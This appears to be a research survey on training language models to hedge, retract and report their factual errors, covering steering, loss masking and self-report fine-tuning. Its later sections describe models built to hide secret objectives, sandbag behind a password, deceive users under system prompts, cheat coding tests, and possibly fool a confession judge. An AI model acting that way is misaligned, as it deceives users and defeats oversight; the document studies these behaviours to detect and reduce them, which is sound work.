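Recall is the share of all checklist items that the answer gets right. Precision is the share it gets right among only the items it addresses. Truthfulness is the average score of all claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist.

Suppose the Sauvestre checklist has eight items, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the truthfulness scores equal the probabilities above. An answer with one true claim from the checklist then earns 0.77. An answer with the five safest claims earns 0.87 if all are true and on the checklist. An answer with all ten claims earns 0.79 if it gets seven items right and one wrong. So an answer of intermediate length now scores highest.

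The weights had a large effect on Qwen2.5-14B. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, recall measures how many supported claims an answer contains, up to 32. The win rates are how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on LongFact and Factory, a harder set of prompts.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
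|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.66 | 0.44 | n/a | n/a |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95% | 82% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 95% | 66% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 37% | 15% |

Combining the rewards raised precision without lowering recall, so gaining one doesn't always mean losing the other. A model can improve both if it has been leaving out facts it knows and including claims it doesn't know to be true.

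A developer could also let the user choose the balance. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral 7B to write biographies to a requested level of accuracy. To make the training data, they split the model's own biographies into claims and asked the model how likely each one was to be true. They dropped the least likely claims until the share of remaining claims supported by Wikipedia reached the target, then used GPT-4 to merge the rest into a paragraph.

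| Share of answers that met the target | 80% true | 90% true | 100% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no training | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Request and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking for a target accuracy had no benefit without training, and even the trained model usually missed the target. The last row also implies, oddly, that a user who wants 80% should ask for 100%, since an answer that is 100% true also meets the 80% target. The trained model evidently doesn't control its accuracy very finely, although it is more accurate on average when the request is stricter.

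### Training a model to mark doubt

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) splits a model's answers into fragments, which are factual statements or reasoning steps, and uses reference answers to find the wrong ones. It then removes them or replaces them with "Unsure from Here", and fine-tunes the model on the edited answers. With the settings chosen for the highest accuracy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's share of correct fragments rose from 51% to 87% across four domains, while its answers kept 53% of the completeness that ordinary fine-tuning gave.

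Unlike examples that open with an apology, training examples like these can show a model how to stop partway through an answer. But "Unsure from Here" gives the reader no claim to consider, whereas a hedge such as "probably" keeps the claim in the answer. Hedges need a checker that takes them into account. If a checker ignores them, the answer that hedges every claim below 0.75 scores 70%, the same as stating all ten claims as fact, while dropping the hedged claims scores 92%. Training with that checker would teach the model to drop claims instead of hedging them.

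Something similar may have happened when Wang and colleagues applied their reward to every claim in the model's reasoning. Results got worse on LongFact, and they suspect that the checker treated tentative steps as false claims. They leave the problem of matching the model's tone to its certainty for future work. One option is to apply the confidence reward from the last section to each claim, so that the model gets the most reward for using "probably" when claims marked that way are true about as often as the word suggests.

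### Where the answer stops agreeing with itself

Decisions about single claims can each be reasonable and still produce an answer that doesn't fit together.

Biographies often open with a line like "Stephen Sauvestre (1847–1919) was a French architect". The model states both dates as fact in that line and later writes that he "probably died in 1919", so the answer expresses two levels of confidence in the same date. A checker that splits the answer into claims won't detect the inconsistency, since both statements are true if the date is right.

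An opening can also commit the model to more claims than it can support. Suppose the model writes "Five buildings made his name" but can support only three. It can invent two more, which is snowballing, or stop at three and contradict its own opening. Claim-level penalties discourage inventing buildings, but they don't correct the opening unless the checker also tests the number five. Because errors become more common through a long answer, the model is most likely to leave out the last items on the list.

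Dropping a claim can also remove the support for a later one. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show this with a maths solution that gives two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets "these equal". A filter that judged each step separately removed one of the expressions but kept the step that set them equal, so the reader couldn't tell what "these" referred to.

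Their remedy is to have GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps depend on which. When the filter removes a step, it also removes everything that depends on it. They set the filter's threshold on solutions that people had already checked, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. For a chosen error rate α, this guarantees

P(every remaining step is true and follows from what precedes it) ≥ 1 − α

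provided that new problems resemble the checked ones. At 90% on this measure, the filter kept close to 80% of the steps.

They also measured the damage that gaps cause. GPT models made errors on 28% of the problems when working from scratch. When they completed a solution that had been filtered at α = 0.05, the error rate fell to 10% with the graph-based filter but only to 26% with the ordinary one. At α = 0.15, the rates were 14% with the graph-based filter and 19% with the ordinary one. Model judges were also better at telling right solutions from wrong ones after graph-based filtering.

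This method filters the answer after the model has written it and involves no training. It doesn't transfer easily to biographies. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops.

The training studies provide much weaker evidence about coherence. When Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare fluency, the model trained with the Wikipedia check beat the ordinary fine-tuned one in only 33 of 100 comparisons, against 75 for the model trained with the sampling check. A fluent answer can still contradict itself, so fluency is not a measure of coherence. Li, Wang and colleagues' win rates measure overall quality. Their model trained on truthfulness alone lost most comparisons on LongFact and Factory even though its recall there was about the same as the original model's, so something other than the number of supported facts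 probably got worse, possibly coherence, readability or length. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report a measure of coherence.

### Planning before writing

A model could avoid many of these problems by choosing its claims before it writes the opening. In hidden reasoning, it would list what it might say, drop the doubtful claims and anything that depends on them, and then write an introduction that matches the remaining claims. In Sauvestre's biography, it would leave the doubtful date of death out of the opening and say that the biography will cover three buildings.

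Planning can also fail. If the plan contains a false claim, the claim can reach both the introduction and the body, which makes the answer consistent but wrong. The model can also add claims that weren't in the plan as it writes the sentences, for example that the arches "made him famous". Deciding claim by claim can catch these additions, but once the reader has seen the opening, the model can only correct it by retracting it.

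A system could check for likely errors both before and during writing. In *HALLUCANA*, a classifier first predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer will be accurate, and the system abstains if the score is too low. While the model writes, the program pauses at uncertain points, looks up to eight tokens ahead along three possible continuations and rules out those that a classifier scores as probably false. If it rules out all three, it writes a full stop, which could leave a sentence unfinished. This method changes how the program picks words without retraining the model, and the initial check doesn't plan what the answer will contain. The paper reports a gain in quality of up to 2.5 times, measured on an index that combines accuracy, number of facts and how often the model responds, but not coherence.

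The training data in *Factuality on Demand* comes closer to planning, because GPT-4 wrote each paragraph from a list of selected claims. But the model trained on those paragraphs writes its answer without making a list first.

Tian, Wang, Li and Gong and their colleagues don't compare planned answers with unplanned ones. Wang and colleagues come closest, with a test in which they had the model summarise its reasoning and checked that summary during training. On biographies, 76% of Qwen's claims were true with the check and 52% without it. For MiMo-7B, 27% were true with the check and 33% without it. A proper comparison would train two copies of a model with the same reward, have only one plan first, and count the false claims, unkept promises, mismatched hedges and missing steps in their answers.

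## Training a model to retract what it has just written

In their original paper on snowballing, Zhang and colleagues suggested training models to retract their own errors. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models retract on their own and how much fine-tuning helps. Fine-tuning made their model retract far more of its errors, but also many correct answers.

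### How often models retract without training

Yang and Jia used two sets of questions that models often get wrong. Wikidata questions ask for someone with a given profession and birthplace. For example, when asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. Celebrity questions ask for a child of a little-known parent. They put wrong answers like this back after the question, as the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue.

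They kept a wrong answer only if the model could recognise the problem when asked separately, for example by correctly saying where Clinton was born, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure to retract. They then measured retraction recall, which is the share of wrong answers that the model retracts, and retraction precision, which is the share of retracted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Recall, Wikidata | Precision, Wikidata | Recall, Celebrity | Precision, Celebrity |
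|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did better, with a recall of 53% on its own set of Wikidata questions, but it still left almost half of its errors unretracted.

Explicit retractions are probably rarer than these figures suggest. The model that judged the replies also had to count remarks that only reveal a conflict. One example in its instructions is a reply that names Guus Hiddink as a football manager born in Sydney, then adds that he was born in Melbourne. (He was born in the Netherlands.) The reply doesn't identify Hiddink as a wrong answer, so it is closer to an unmarked contradiction.

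The wording of the question also had a large effect on recall. Llama's recall rose to 46% when the question began "Can you name", and fell to 6% when it ended "Just name one." In the original test, Llama stopped right after the name 74% of the time. Adding "is" after the name, so that the model had to say something about the person, raised recall on Wikidata to 57%. It didn't raise recall on Celebrity, so stopping early explains only some of the missed retractions.

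### The belief probe and steering

When a model does not retract an answer that it can recognise as wrong in a separate conversation, it might represent the answer as wrong but not say so, or it might not represent the answer as wrong while it is writing.

Yang and Jia trained a probe on the model's internal state just after it gives an answer. The training data were 2,400 general-knowledge questions, half paired with right answers and half with wrong ones, and did not involve retraction. They call the probe's score the model's "belief" that the answer is correct.

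On the retraction tests, this score predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but much better whether the model would retract it. So the second explanation fits better. Just after the model writes a wrong answer, its internal state often resembles its state after a right one. Ordinary measures of uncertainty, such as how much repeated answers vary, predicted retraction barely better than chance.

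The researchers then changed the internal state directly, which they call steering:

v = (average state after right answers) − (average state after wrong answers)

h′ = h ± αv

Here, h is the state at the last token of the answer, h′ is the altered state, and α controls the size of the change. Subtracting the direction v made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and adding it reduced retractions to nearly zero. This is good evidence that v affects retraction and doesn't just correlate with it.

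However, subtracting v doesn't help a model choose which answers to retract. Llama's recall on Wikidata rose to 93%, but its precision fell to 52%, which means it also retracted about 87% of the correct answers. A more selective version first uses another probe, trained on the model's own right and wrong answers, to decide which way to steer. This gave 74% recall and 81% precision.

Steering also had some effect on maths. Yang and Jia took 188 incorrect solutions and subtracted v around the first mistake, after which Llama reached the right answer 38% of the time. But adding v, which should discourage retraction, still led to the right answer 18% of the time, so about half of the gain may come from disturbing the model at that point in either direction.

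### Fine-tuning when most answers are right

Yang and Jia fine-tuned models on answers followed by "is the correct answer" when right and "is not the correct answer" when wrong. Training Llama on about 1,900 Wikidata examples raised its recall on other Wikidata questions from 0.26 to 0.85, but lowered its precision from 0.90 to 0.78. The belief score also matched the facts more closely after training, so the model seems to have learned more than to repeat a phrase.

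Even with a precision of 0.78, a model can retract many right answers, depending on how many answers in the test are wrong. Llama's Wikidata test had 1,202 answers, and half were evidently wrong, since the researchers aimed for an even split and the reported recall of 0.2579 equals 155/601. The reported figures imply that the trained model retracted 508 of the 601 wrong answers and 142 of the 601 right ones, a false retraction rate of about 24%, up from 3% before training.

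If w is the share of answers that are wrong, R is the recall and F is the false retraction rate, then

precision = wR / (wR + (1 − w)F)

Most models in ordinary use are right more than half of the time. Here is what the same rates would produce for 1,000 answers of which only 100 are wrong:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Justified retractions |
|---|---|---|---|
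| No training | 26 of 100 | 25 of 900 | 50% |
| Selective steering | 74 of 100 | 162 of 900 | 31% |
| Fine-tuning | 85 of 100 | 213 of 900 | 28% |

Fine-tuning makes the model retract 59 more errors but also 187 more correct answers, so it is worthwhile only if an unretracted error does more than about three times the harm of a false retraction. Users might also learn to ignore the retractions, since almost three in four would be wrong.

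The real rates could be higher or lower than these. The models gave few correct answers to these questions, so the researchers added some from the reference data, and a model may be more likely to retract a correct answer that it didn't produce itself. The test also leaves out errors that the model can't recognise even when asked, so recall would probably be lower in ordinary use. A developer could train on a more realistic mix of right and wrong answers, which should reduce false retractions but also lower recall somewhat.

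### Errors in the model's own text

Models are better at correcting a mistake when it appears in the user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either there or at the start of the model's own reply, and defined

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the mistake it must correct is in its own output rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's, but 28% of the time when the mistake is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without hidden reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average by 89% without any training.

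Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data. The median example in ordinary instruction datasets contained no correction markers (words like "Wait" and "However"), while the medians in two datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. The comparison is crude because reasoning examples are longer and contain more words of every kind. But fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%, which is more direct evidence that the data matter.

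Most of these mistakes were planted, though. When Tsui moved errors that models had actually made into the user's message, the models caught only 4–11% of them. Prompting a model to reconsider is therefore unlikely to fix most real errors.

### Building the correction data

These results suggest a procedure for building training data:

1. Sample answers from the model that will be trained, and find the false statements in them.
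2. Ask the model about each false statement separately, to see whether it can recognise the error and whether it can supply the right fact.
3. Cut the answer off right after the false statement, then write a retraction that says exactly what was wrong. Add the right fact only if the model can produce it, because training on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to invent.
4. Add many answers without errors that continue normally, including some with surprising but true statements.
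5. Decide whether to train on the false statement as well as the retraction.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models learn self-correction poorly from errors planted in correct text, although these would be easier to obtain than the model's own errors. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to multiplication problems and small sudokus. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

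On sudoku, the trained Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a copy of the model that had trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, the corresponding figures for Gemma 3 were 83% and 20%. The planted multiplication errors were realistic. When the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for each real one, the planted errors included exact matches for at least 95% of the real errors.

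One possible explanation is that a planted error usually replaces a step the model would have got right, so the model can recognise it as unlikely text, whereas the model's own errors are steps to which it assigned a high probability.

Recognising an error also doesn't guarantee a good correction. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of these model-made errors but corrected only 40%, and sometimes it repeated the wrong step. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B off topic and trained it on examples of returning to the question. More training examples produced more attempts at correction, but the attempts did not succeed more often. The steering may have continued to interfere with the corrections.

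### Whether to train on the error

Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token in the target text more probable, including any false ones. Loss masking prevents this by leaving chosen tokens out of the training loss:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for masked tokens and 1 for the rest. The model still reads the masked tokens as context. Suppose the training text is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. That date is wrong. It opened in 1889." If the developer masks "1899", training makes the retraction more probable after the false date without making the false date more probable. Without the mask, the model might learn to make the mistake and then correct it.

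Yang and Jia computed the loss over the whole reply, apparently including the wrong name. Because their test supplies the name, it can't show whether training made the model give wrong names more often. To check this, a developer would have to let the trained model write its answers from the first word.

Some evidence suggests that masking isn't always necessary. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on computer-generated maths problems, with wrong steps inserted at random and followed by a marker meaning "go back". When each step had a 50% chance of an inserted error, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to 94%, and masking the errors made little difference. The models didn't pick up the habit of making mistakes either, using the marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem when each step had a 20% chance of an inserted error.

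But in those data the correct steps remained more likely than any particular random error. Factual errors are different because they tend to be specific wrong answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. Training on these answers without a mask could make them even more likely.

Ye and colleagues also found that detection is much easier to train than correction. After a very small change, a model pretrained on error-free solutions could detect errors with 99% accuracy. However, they could not teach such a model to correct its errors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. Yang and Jia used LoRA successfully, but their models only had to say whether an answer was wrong. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to train a model just to retract its errors than to require a replacement fact each time.

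### Learned self-verification

Altinisik and colleagues tested masking on factual errors while training models to check a draft answer before giving it to the user. This is learned self-verification, and each training example has these stages:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. A question probes the draft, for example by rephrasing the original question.
3. The model answers this question without seeing the draft.
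4. With the probe question and its answer in view, the model answers the original question again.
5. A verdict says whether the two answers to the original question agree.

The final reply gives the draft answer if it passes the consistency check and abstains if it fails. A stronger model writes the probe questions and verdicts for the training data. After training, the model writes every stage itself. The training data excludes examples in which a wrong draft passed the check or a right one failed, so it doesn't prepare the model for errors that it repeats consistently.

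They compared training on everything ("no masking"), masking only the false answers ("minimal"), and masking everything up to the last false answer ("span"). The table shows the percentages of trivia questions for which the model's final answer was right or wrong; it abstained on the rest.

| Model | Before training | No masking | Minimal masking | Span masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 49.3 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 17.5 | 55.5 / 19.6 |
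| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 46.6 / 11.0 | 50.0 / 13.7 | 52.2 / 19.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 70.5 / 6.6 | 74.3 / 9.7 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 73.8 / 10.4 | 75.0 / 10.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |

With minimal masking, Gemma-2-2B lost about 0.2 right answers for each error it avoided, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about 1. With the supervised abstention training described earlier, they lost 0.4 and 1.8, respectively.

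Masking preserved more right answers in all eight trained models, but training without it gave the fewest wrong answers in five. Altinisik and colleagues think training without a mask reinforces false content. If so, this may mostly affect the drafts. A model that drafts more wrong answers but catches them in the check will abstain more often without making more false statements to the user. With visible retraction, the user would read all those wrong drafts, so masking probably matters more there.

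The same study offers more evidence for training a model on its own errors. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 30% of questions after training on its own examples, but on only 0.3% after training on examples from Gemma-2-9B.

### Rewarding retractions

Reinforcement learning can't reward a retraction that the model never writes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the model to reconsider claims that a probe flags as probably false. In a separate context, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Other probes, trained to imitate a stronger model with web search, score the retractions and corrections. They trained Gemma-3-12B this way on questions that call for long factual answers. When the system is in use, it replaces the flagged claim with the best of 32 attempts, and the model continues the answer from there.

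The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims by itself, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the corrections make the model more cautious, and answers with inserted corrections did contain slightly fewer claims (59 against 64). Alternatively, the corrections could stop errors from spreading.

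Even so, the system flagged only 56% of hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those, so it dealt properly with about a third of all hallucinations. About 15% of the flagged claims were true, which creates a risk of false retractions. Heavy correction also occasionally made the rest of the answer incoherent. Without the outside probe, only the 10% reduction remains, so the trained model does not reliably retract errors by itself.

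### Visible retraction or hidden correction

A reasoning model can correct a draft before the user sees any of it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Success rates fell by an average of 62 percentage points, except in the reasoning model R1, which showed no meaningful drop. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models from their study because these models retract often, though such models also waste effort on unnecessary alternatives.

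| | Visible retraction | Correction in hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra text when the model suspects an error | Extra text and a delay before every checked answer |
| The model catches an error | Reader sees the false statement and its retraction | Reader sees the corrected answer or an abstention |
| The model rejects a correct statement | Reader sees the statement and a false retraction | Correct statement disappears |
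| Main risk | Reader uses the statement before reaching the retraction | Final answer doesn't follow from the reasoning |

Hidden correction is better for the reader when it works, since a false statement can do harm even if a retraction follows. It takes more computation because the model has to check right answers as well as wrong ones. It also hides useful information. Someone who sees a model retract two dates has reason to check the third, and someone who sees a suspicious retraction can look up the original statement.

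Developers may be tempted to make corrections less noticeable. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model starts the answer and another model continues it. If the opening is wrong, the prompt tells the second model to change direction without explaining the mistake, and to treat an absurd opening as a deliberate joke. The answer may read smoothly, but the system is designed to leave the contradiction unmarked.

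Correcting errors in hidden reasoning works only if the final text follows that reasoning. The model may reject a date in its reasoning and then state it anyway, or express doubt in its reasoning and certainty in its answer. The tests on unanswerable questions suggested that this happens. The results for learned self-verification don't show how often, because a wrong final answer could come from a wrong verdict or from the model ignoring a correct one.

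A developer could tell these cases apart by reversing the verdict in the hidden reasoning and seeing whether the final answer changes. For longer answers, the test should also count the claims in the answer that the reasoning rejected or never checked. The hidden reasoning has already finished when a new claim appears in the answer, so if that claim is false, the model needs to be able to retract it in the answer itself.

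## Training a model to report errors in its earlier answers

Self-report training fine-tunes a model on exchanges in which it answers a question, someone asks whether the answer was right, and the model replies truthfully, even if this means contradicting itself. Unlike an unprompted retraction, this doesn't help a reader who leaves after the first answer, because the model admits an error only when asked. A developer can avoid this problem by having a program ask after every answer, as R-Tuning does.

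Most of the research comes from people who worry about deception. They want models to reveal hidden goals and broken rules, and are interested in factual errors such as wrong dates mainly as practice material. Some of their results look rather different if the goal is to reduce hallucination.

### Honesty and accuracy

An accurate statement matches the facts, and an honest one matches what the model believes. "Belief" here means something practical, namely the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt or its training pushes it towards another. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from Anthropic, define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Honesty and accuracy can come apart in both directions:

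| What the model believes | What it writes | Honest | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | 1889 | Yes | Yes |
| The tower opened in 1889 | 1899 | No | No |
| The tower opened in 1899 | 1899 | Yes | No |
| The tower opened in 1899 | 1889 | No | Yes |

Honesty training can help in the second case, because the model has a better answer than the one it gave. In the third case, a perfectly honest model will confirm the false date when asked about it.

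Wang and colleagues define a lie broadly enough to include a genuine mistake that the model can recognise as one, so GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 would qualify. Many snowballed errors are lies in this sense, although nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

### Three designs

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method along with many others. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a third design, the "confession", as a proof of concept.

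| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer in the training data | Right half the time, wrong half the time | A deceptive answer in half the data, none in the rest | Whatever the model writes for an ordinary training task |
| Does the model train on it? | Yes, even when it is false | No | Yes, with the usual reward |
| Request | "Is your last response correct?" | A question about the answer or about the model's goals | A system message asking for a report |
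| Target | A fixed "yes" or "no" reply | An honest reply that Claude wrote under instructions to be honest | The model's own report, which a second model scores |

### Training a model to lie and then admit it

Li and colleagues used 385 high-school questions, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, for a total of 770 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the first answers as well as the replies, so they deliberately taught it to get some questions wrong.

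GPT-4.1 hardly needed training to report such errors. On new, simple factual questions with a right or wrong answer already filled in, it judged the answer correctly 99% of the time before training and 96% afterwards. But the training made its own first answers to such questions much worse, and 39% of them were now false.

The benefit showed up in a very different test, in which the researchers gave the model an ordinary task and a secret one, and told it not to reveal the second. In one case it had to book travel while favouring American Airlines, despite the higher prices. In another it posed as a tutor while trying to get the student's email address. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one, while the trained model almost always admitted it and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without a secret task. When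 questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

The training improved the model's later admissions, but the model still carried out its secret tasks about as often as before.

Some of this improvement may come from the model becoming less obedient. Confessing here means breaking an instruction to keep quiet, and after training the model followed system instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%). Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience is the main cause, but they recommend tests in which the model can be honest without breaking an instruction.

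Two further experiments suggest that the full training works by creating some dishonesty and then removing it. Training only on the replies, and not on the false answers, sharply reduced detection of hidden objectives on two of the tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task. A plausible reason is that GPT-4.1 already reported its errors honestly, so the replies alone had nothing to correct. Training only on the first answers, half of them false, reduced the accuracy of its reports from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%.

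The second experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training replies matched the facts, so that the model called its usual wrong answer false, most of the honesty on other tasks disappeared. When the replies matched the model's belief, so that it called the wrong answer true and the right answer false, much of that honesty came back.

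The data that best taught the model to be candid about secret tasks also taught it to stand by falsehoods it believed, which complicates using the method against hallucination.

### The model's own errors and foreign errors

A model that gives false answers 39% of the time is no use to the public. In a 2026 follow-up, Purvi Chaurasia and two of the original researchers, Tan and Li, tried to avoid the damage by training GPT-4.1 on mistakes it already made.

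Li and colleagues call the errors in their data "on-policy" because the trained model learns to produce them, while Chaurasia and colleagues call the same kind of error "off-policy" because the original model never produces it. A simpler choice is to call an error "own" if the original model makes it and "foreign" if it doesn't.

They sampled ten answers from GPT-4.1 to each question in MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. In one version of the training data, the wrong answers came from the model's samples, and in the other they came from options the model never chose. Both versions used the same questions, format and wording.

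| GPT-4.1 | No training | Foreign errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to questions the original model got right | "Essentially 0%" or 9% | 48% | 11% |
| Honesty score under pressure to conceal | About 5 | 48 | 5 |
| Disowned foreign wrong answers | n/a | 89% | 89% |
| Disowned its own wrong answers | n/a | 27% | 47% |

The post gives two figures for the original model's error rate, "essentially 0%" in the introduction and 9% in the results. Perhaps the first reflects how the questions were picked and the second is the model's error rate when it answered them again. Measured from 0%, training on the model's own errors added 11 percentage points of false answers, and training on foreign errors added 48. Measured from 9%, the increases were 2 and 39 points. The post also reports that the model from *Spilling the Beans* got 43% of the questions wrong.

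It makes sense that training a model on its own errors does less damage than training it on errors from other sources. If a model is right about 60% of the time on a set of questions, training it on its own answers with half of them wrong requires only a small change in its behavior. Errors from other sources teach it to give answers it would otherwise never give, and this habit evidently spreads to other questions.

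The honesty score comes from a test in which the model's answer was already filled in and a system prompt told the model to argue for it and hide any mistake:

score = (% of wrong answers disowned) − (% of right answers disowned)

A model scores 0 if it disowns all of its answers or none of them. Without any pressure, the original model and both trained models scored well. An instruction to defend the answer made the original model unreliable, but not the trained ones. Among the instructions, only the one to conceal mistakes produced a large gap between the two trained models. The gap was also large when the models had hidden objectives, with the model trained on errors that were not its own confessing almost perfectly and the other doing much worse.

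Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them teaches it nothing about honesty. But training on wrong answers that the model gave 13% of the time transferred no better than training on those it gave 65% of the time. The second was that the model learned only a narrow habit of rejecting its own answers, but it rejected wrong answers it hadn't produced as often as the other model did. They guess that reporting transfers when it agrees with the model's beliefs. They couldn't look inside the model because GPT-4.1 is closed.

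They call the outcome a negative result, which it is if the aim is to uncover hidden objectives. It looks more encouraging for hallucination, because the errors users encounter are the model's own. The model trained on its own errors disowned 47% of those, against 27% for the other model, and kept most of its accuracy. They don't report how often each model disowned its own right answers. If the model trained on its own errors did that more often too, some of its lead comes only from saying "no" more readily, which can do a lot of harm when most answers are right, as it did with the fine-tuned retraction model.

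All of these results come from one model and mostly from one random seed, so the smaller differences could easily change if the experiments were repeated. The test of belief strength used a small sample and a single evaluation.

### Training on admissions of deception

Wang and colleagues built their training data from about 10,000 system prompts that push a model towards deception. One tells an automotive assistant to play down serious faults. In half of the data, the assistant first gives a deceptive answer, such as telling a driver that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about. The user then asks whether the answer was honest, and the model learns to admit that it was not. In the other half, the user asks straight away whether the assistant has deceptive instructions, and the model learns to say yes.

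They tested the trained models in five settings:

- Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose.
- A role in the system prompt puts pressure on the same model to misstate facts it knows.
- A version trained to underperform does maths badly unless the prompt contains a password.
- Another follows coded instructions and denies knowing about them.
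- A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 pursues a hidden goal and denies having one.

None of these settings appeared in the training data. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also prompted the models to be honest. Fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as code or web text, had much less effect, so the increase wasn't simply due to the models losing the ability to lie.

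The first answer does improve here. In the first three settings, the score depends on the direct answer to the user's question, not on any later admission. In the maths setting, for example, the best method recovered 58% of the performance that the password unlocks. In the last two settings, the question is about the model itself, so an honest first answer is a kind of report.

However, the direct questions about deceptive instructions, used alone, produced the most honest answers. The follow-up questions about a previous answer, which are the half of the data most like self-report training, were better for lie detection, where the model judges whether a given transcript contains falsehoods. It therefore seems that a model's answers become more honest when it practices answering honestly in the first place, and that practice at admitting a lie mostly helps it spot lies.

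Lie detection had little room to improve. Wang and colleagues measured it by the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing would score 0.5. Without honesty training, the models averaged 0.82 on their own statements, and the best method reached 0.88. The models detected their lies better when the researchers quoted the conversation back to them than when a user asked about the previous turn. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct a mistake more readily when it appears in the user's message.

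It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary hallucination. In every setting, the researchers chose or created a model that had the right information and withheld it, whereas a model that makes up Adam Kalai's birthday may have no record of the date. Three of the five models were also trained specifically to lie or hide something, and Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that such models may not resemble ones whose dishonesty arises naturally.

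### Confessions

In OpenAI's method, the model produces a second output during reinforcement learning. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report with three parts: every instruction and goal the answer should have satisfied, an analysis of whether it did, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model scores the report for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get another for reporting that it cheated.

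The obvious worry is that the model will learn to fool this judge as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Let h be the probability that a false report gets past the judge, and q the probability that the judge accepts an honest one. Honesty pays if

q > h

Suppose a model has passed a coding test by using a trick. A false report might succeed half the time, so h = 0.5. But an honest report can point to the exact lines that carry out the trick, which makes it easy to check, so its chance of success, q, should be well above 0.5.

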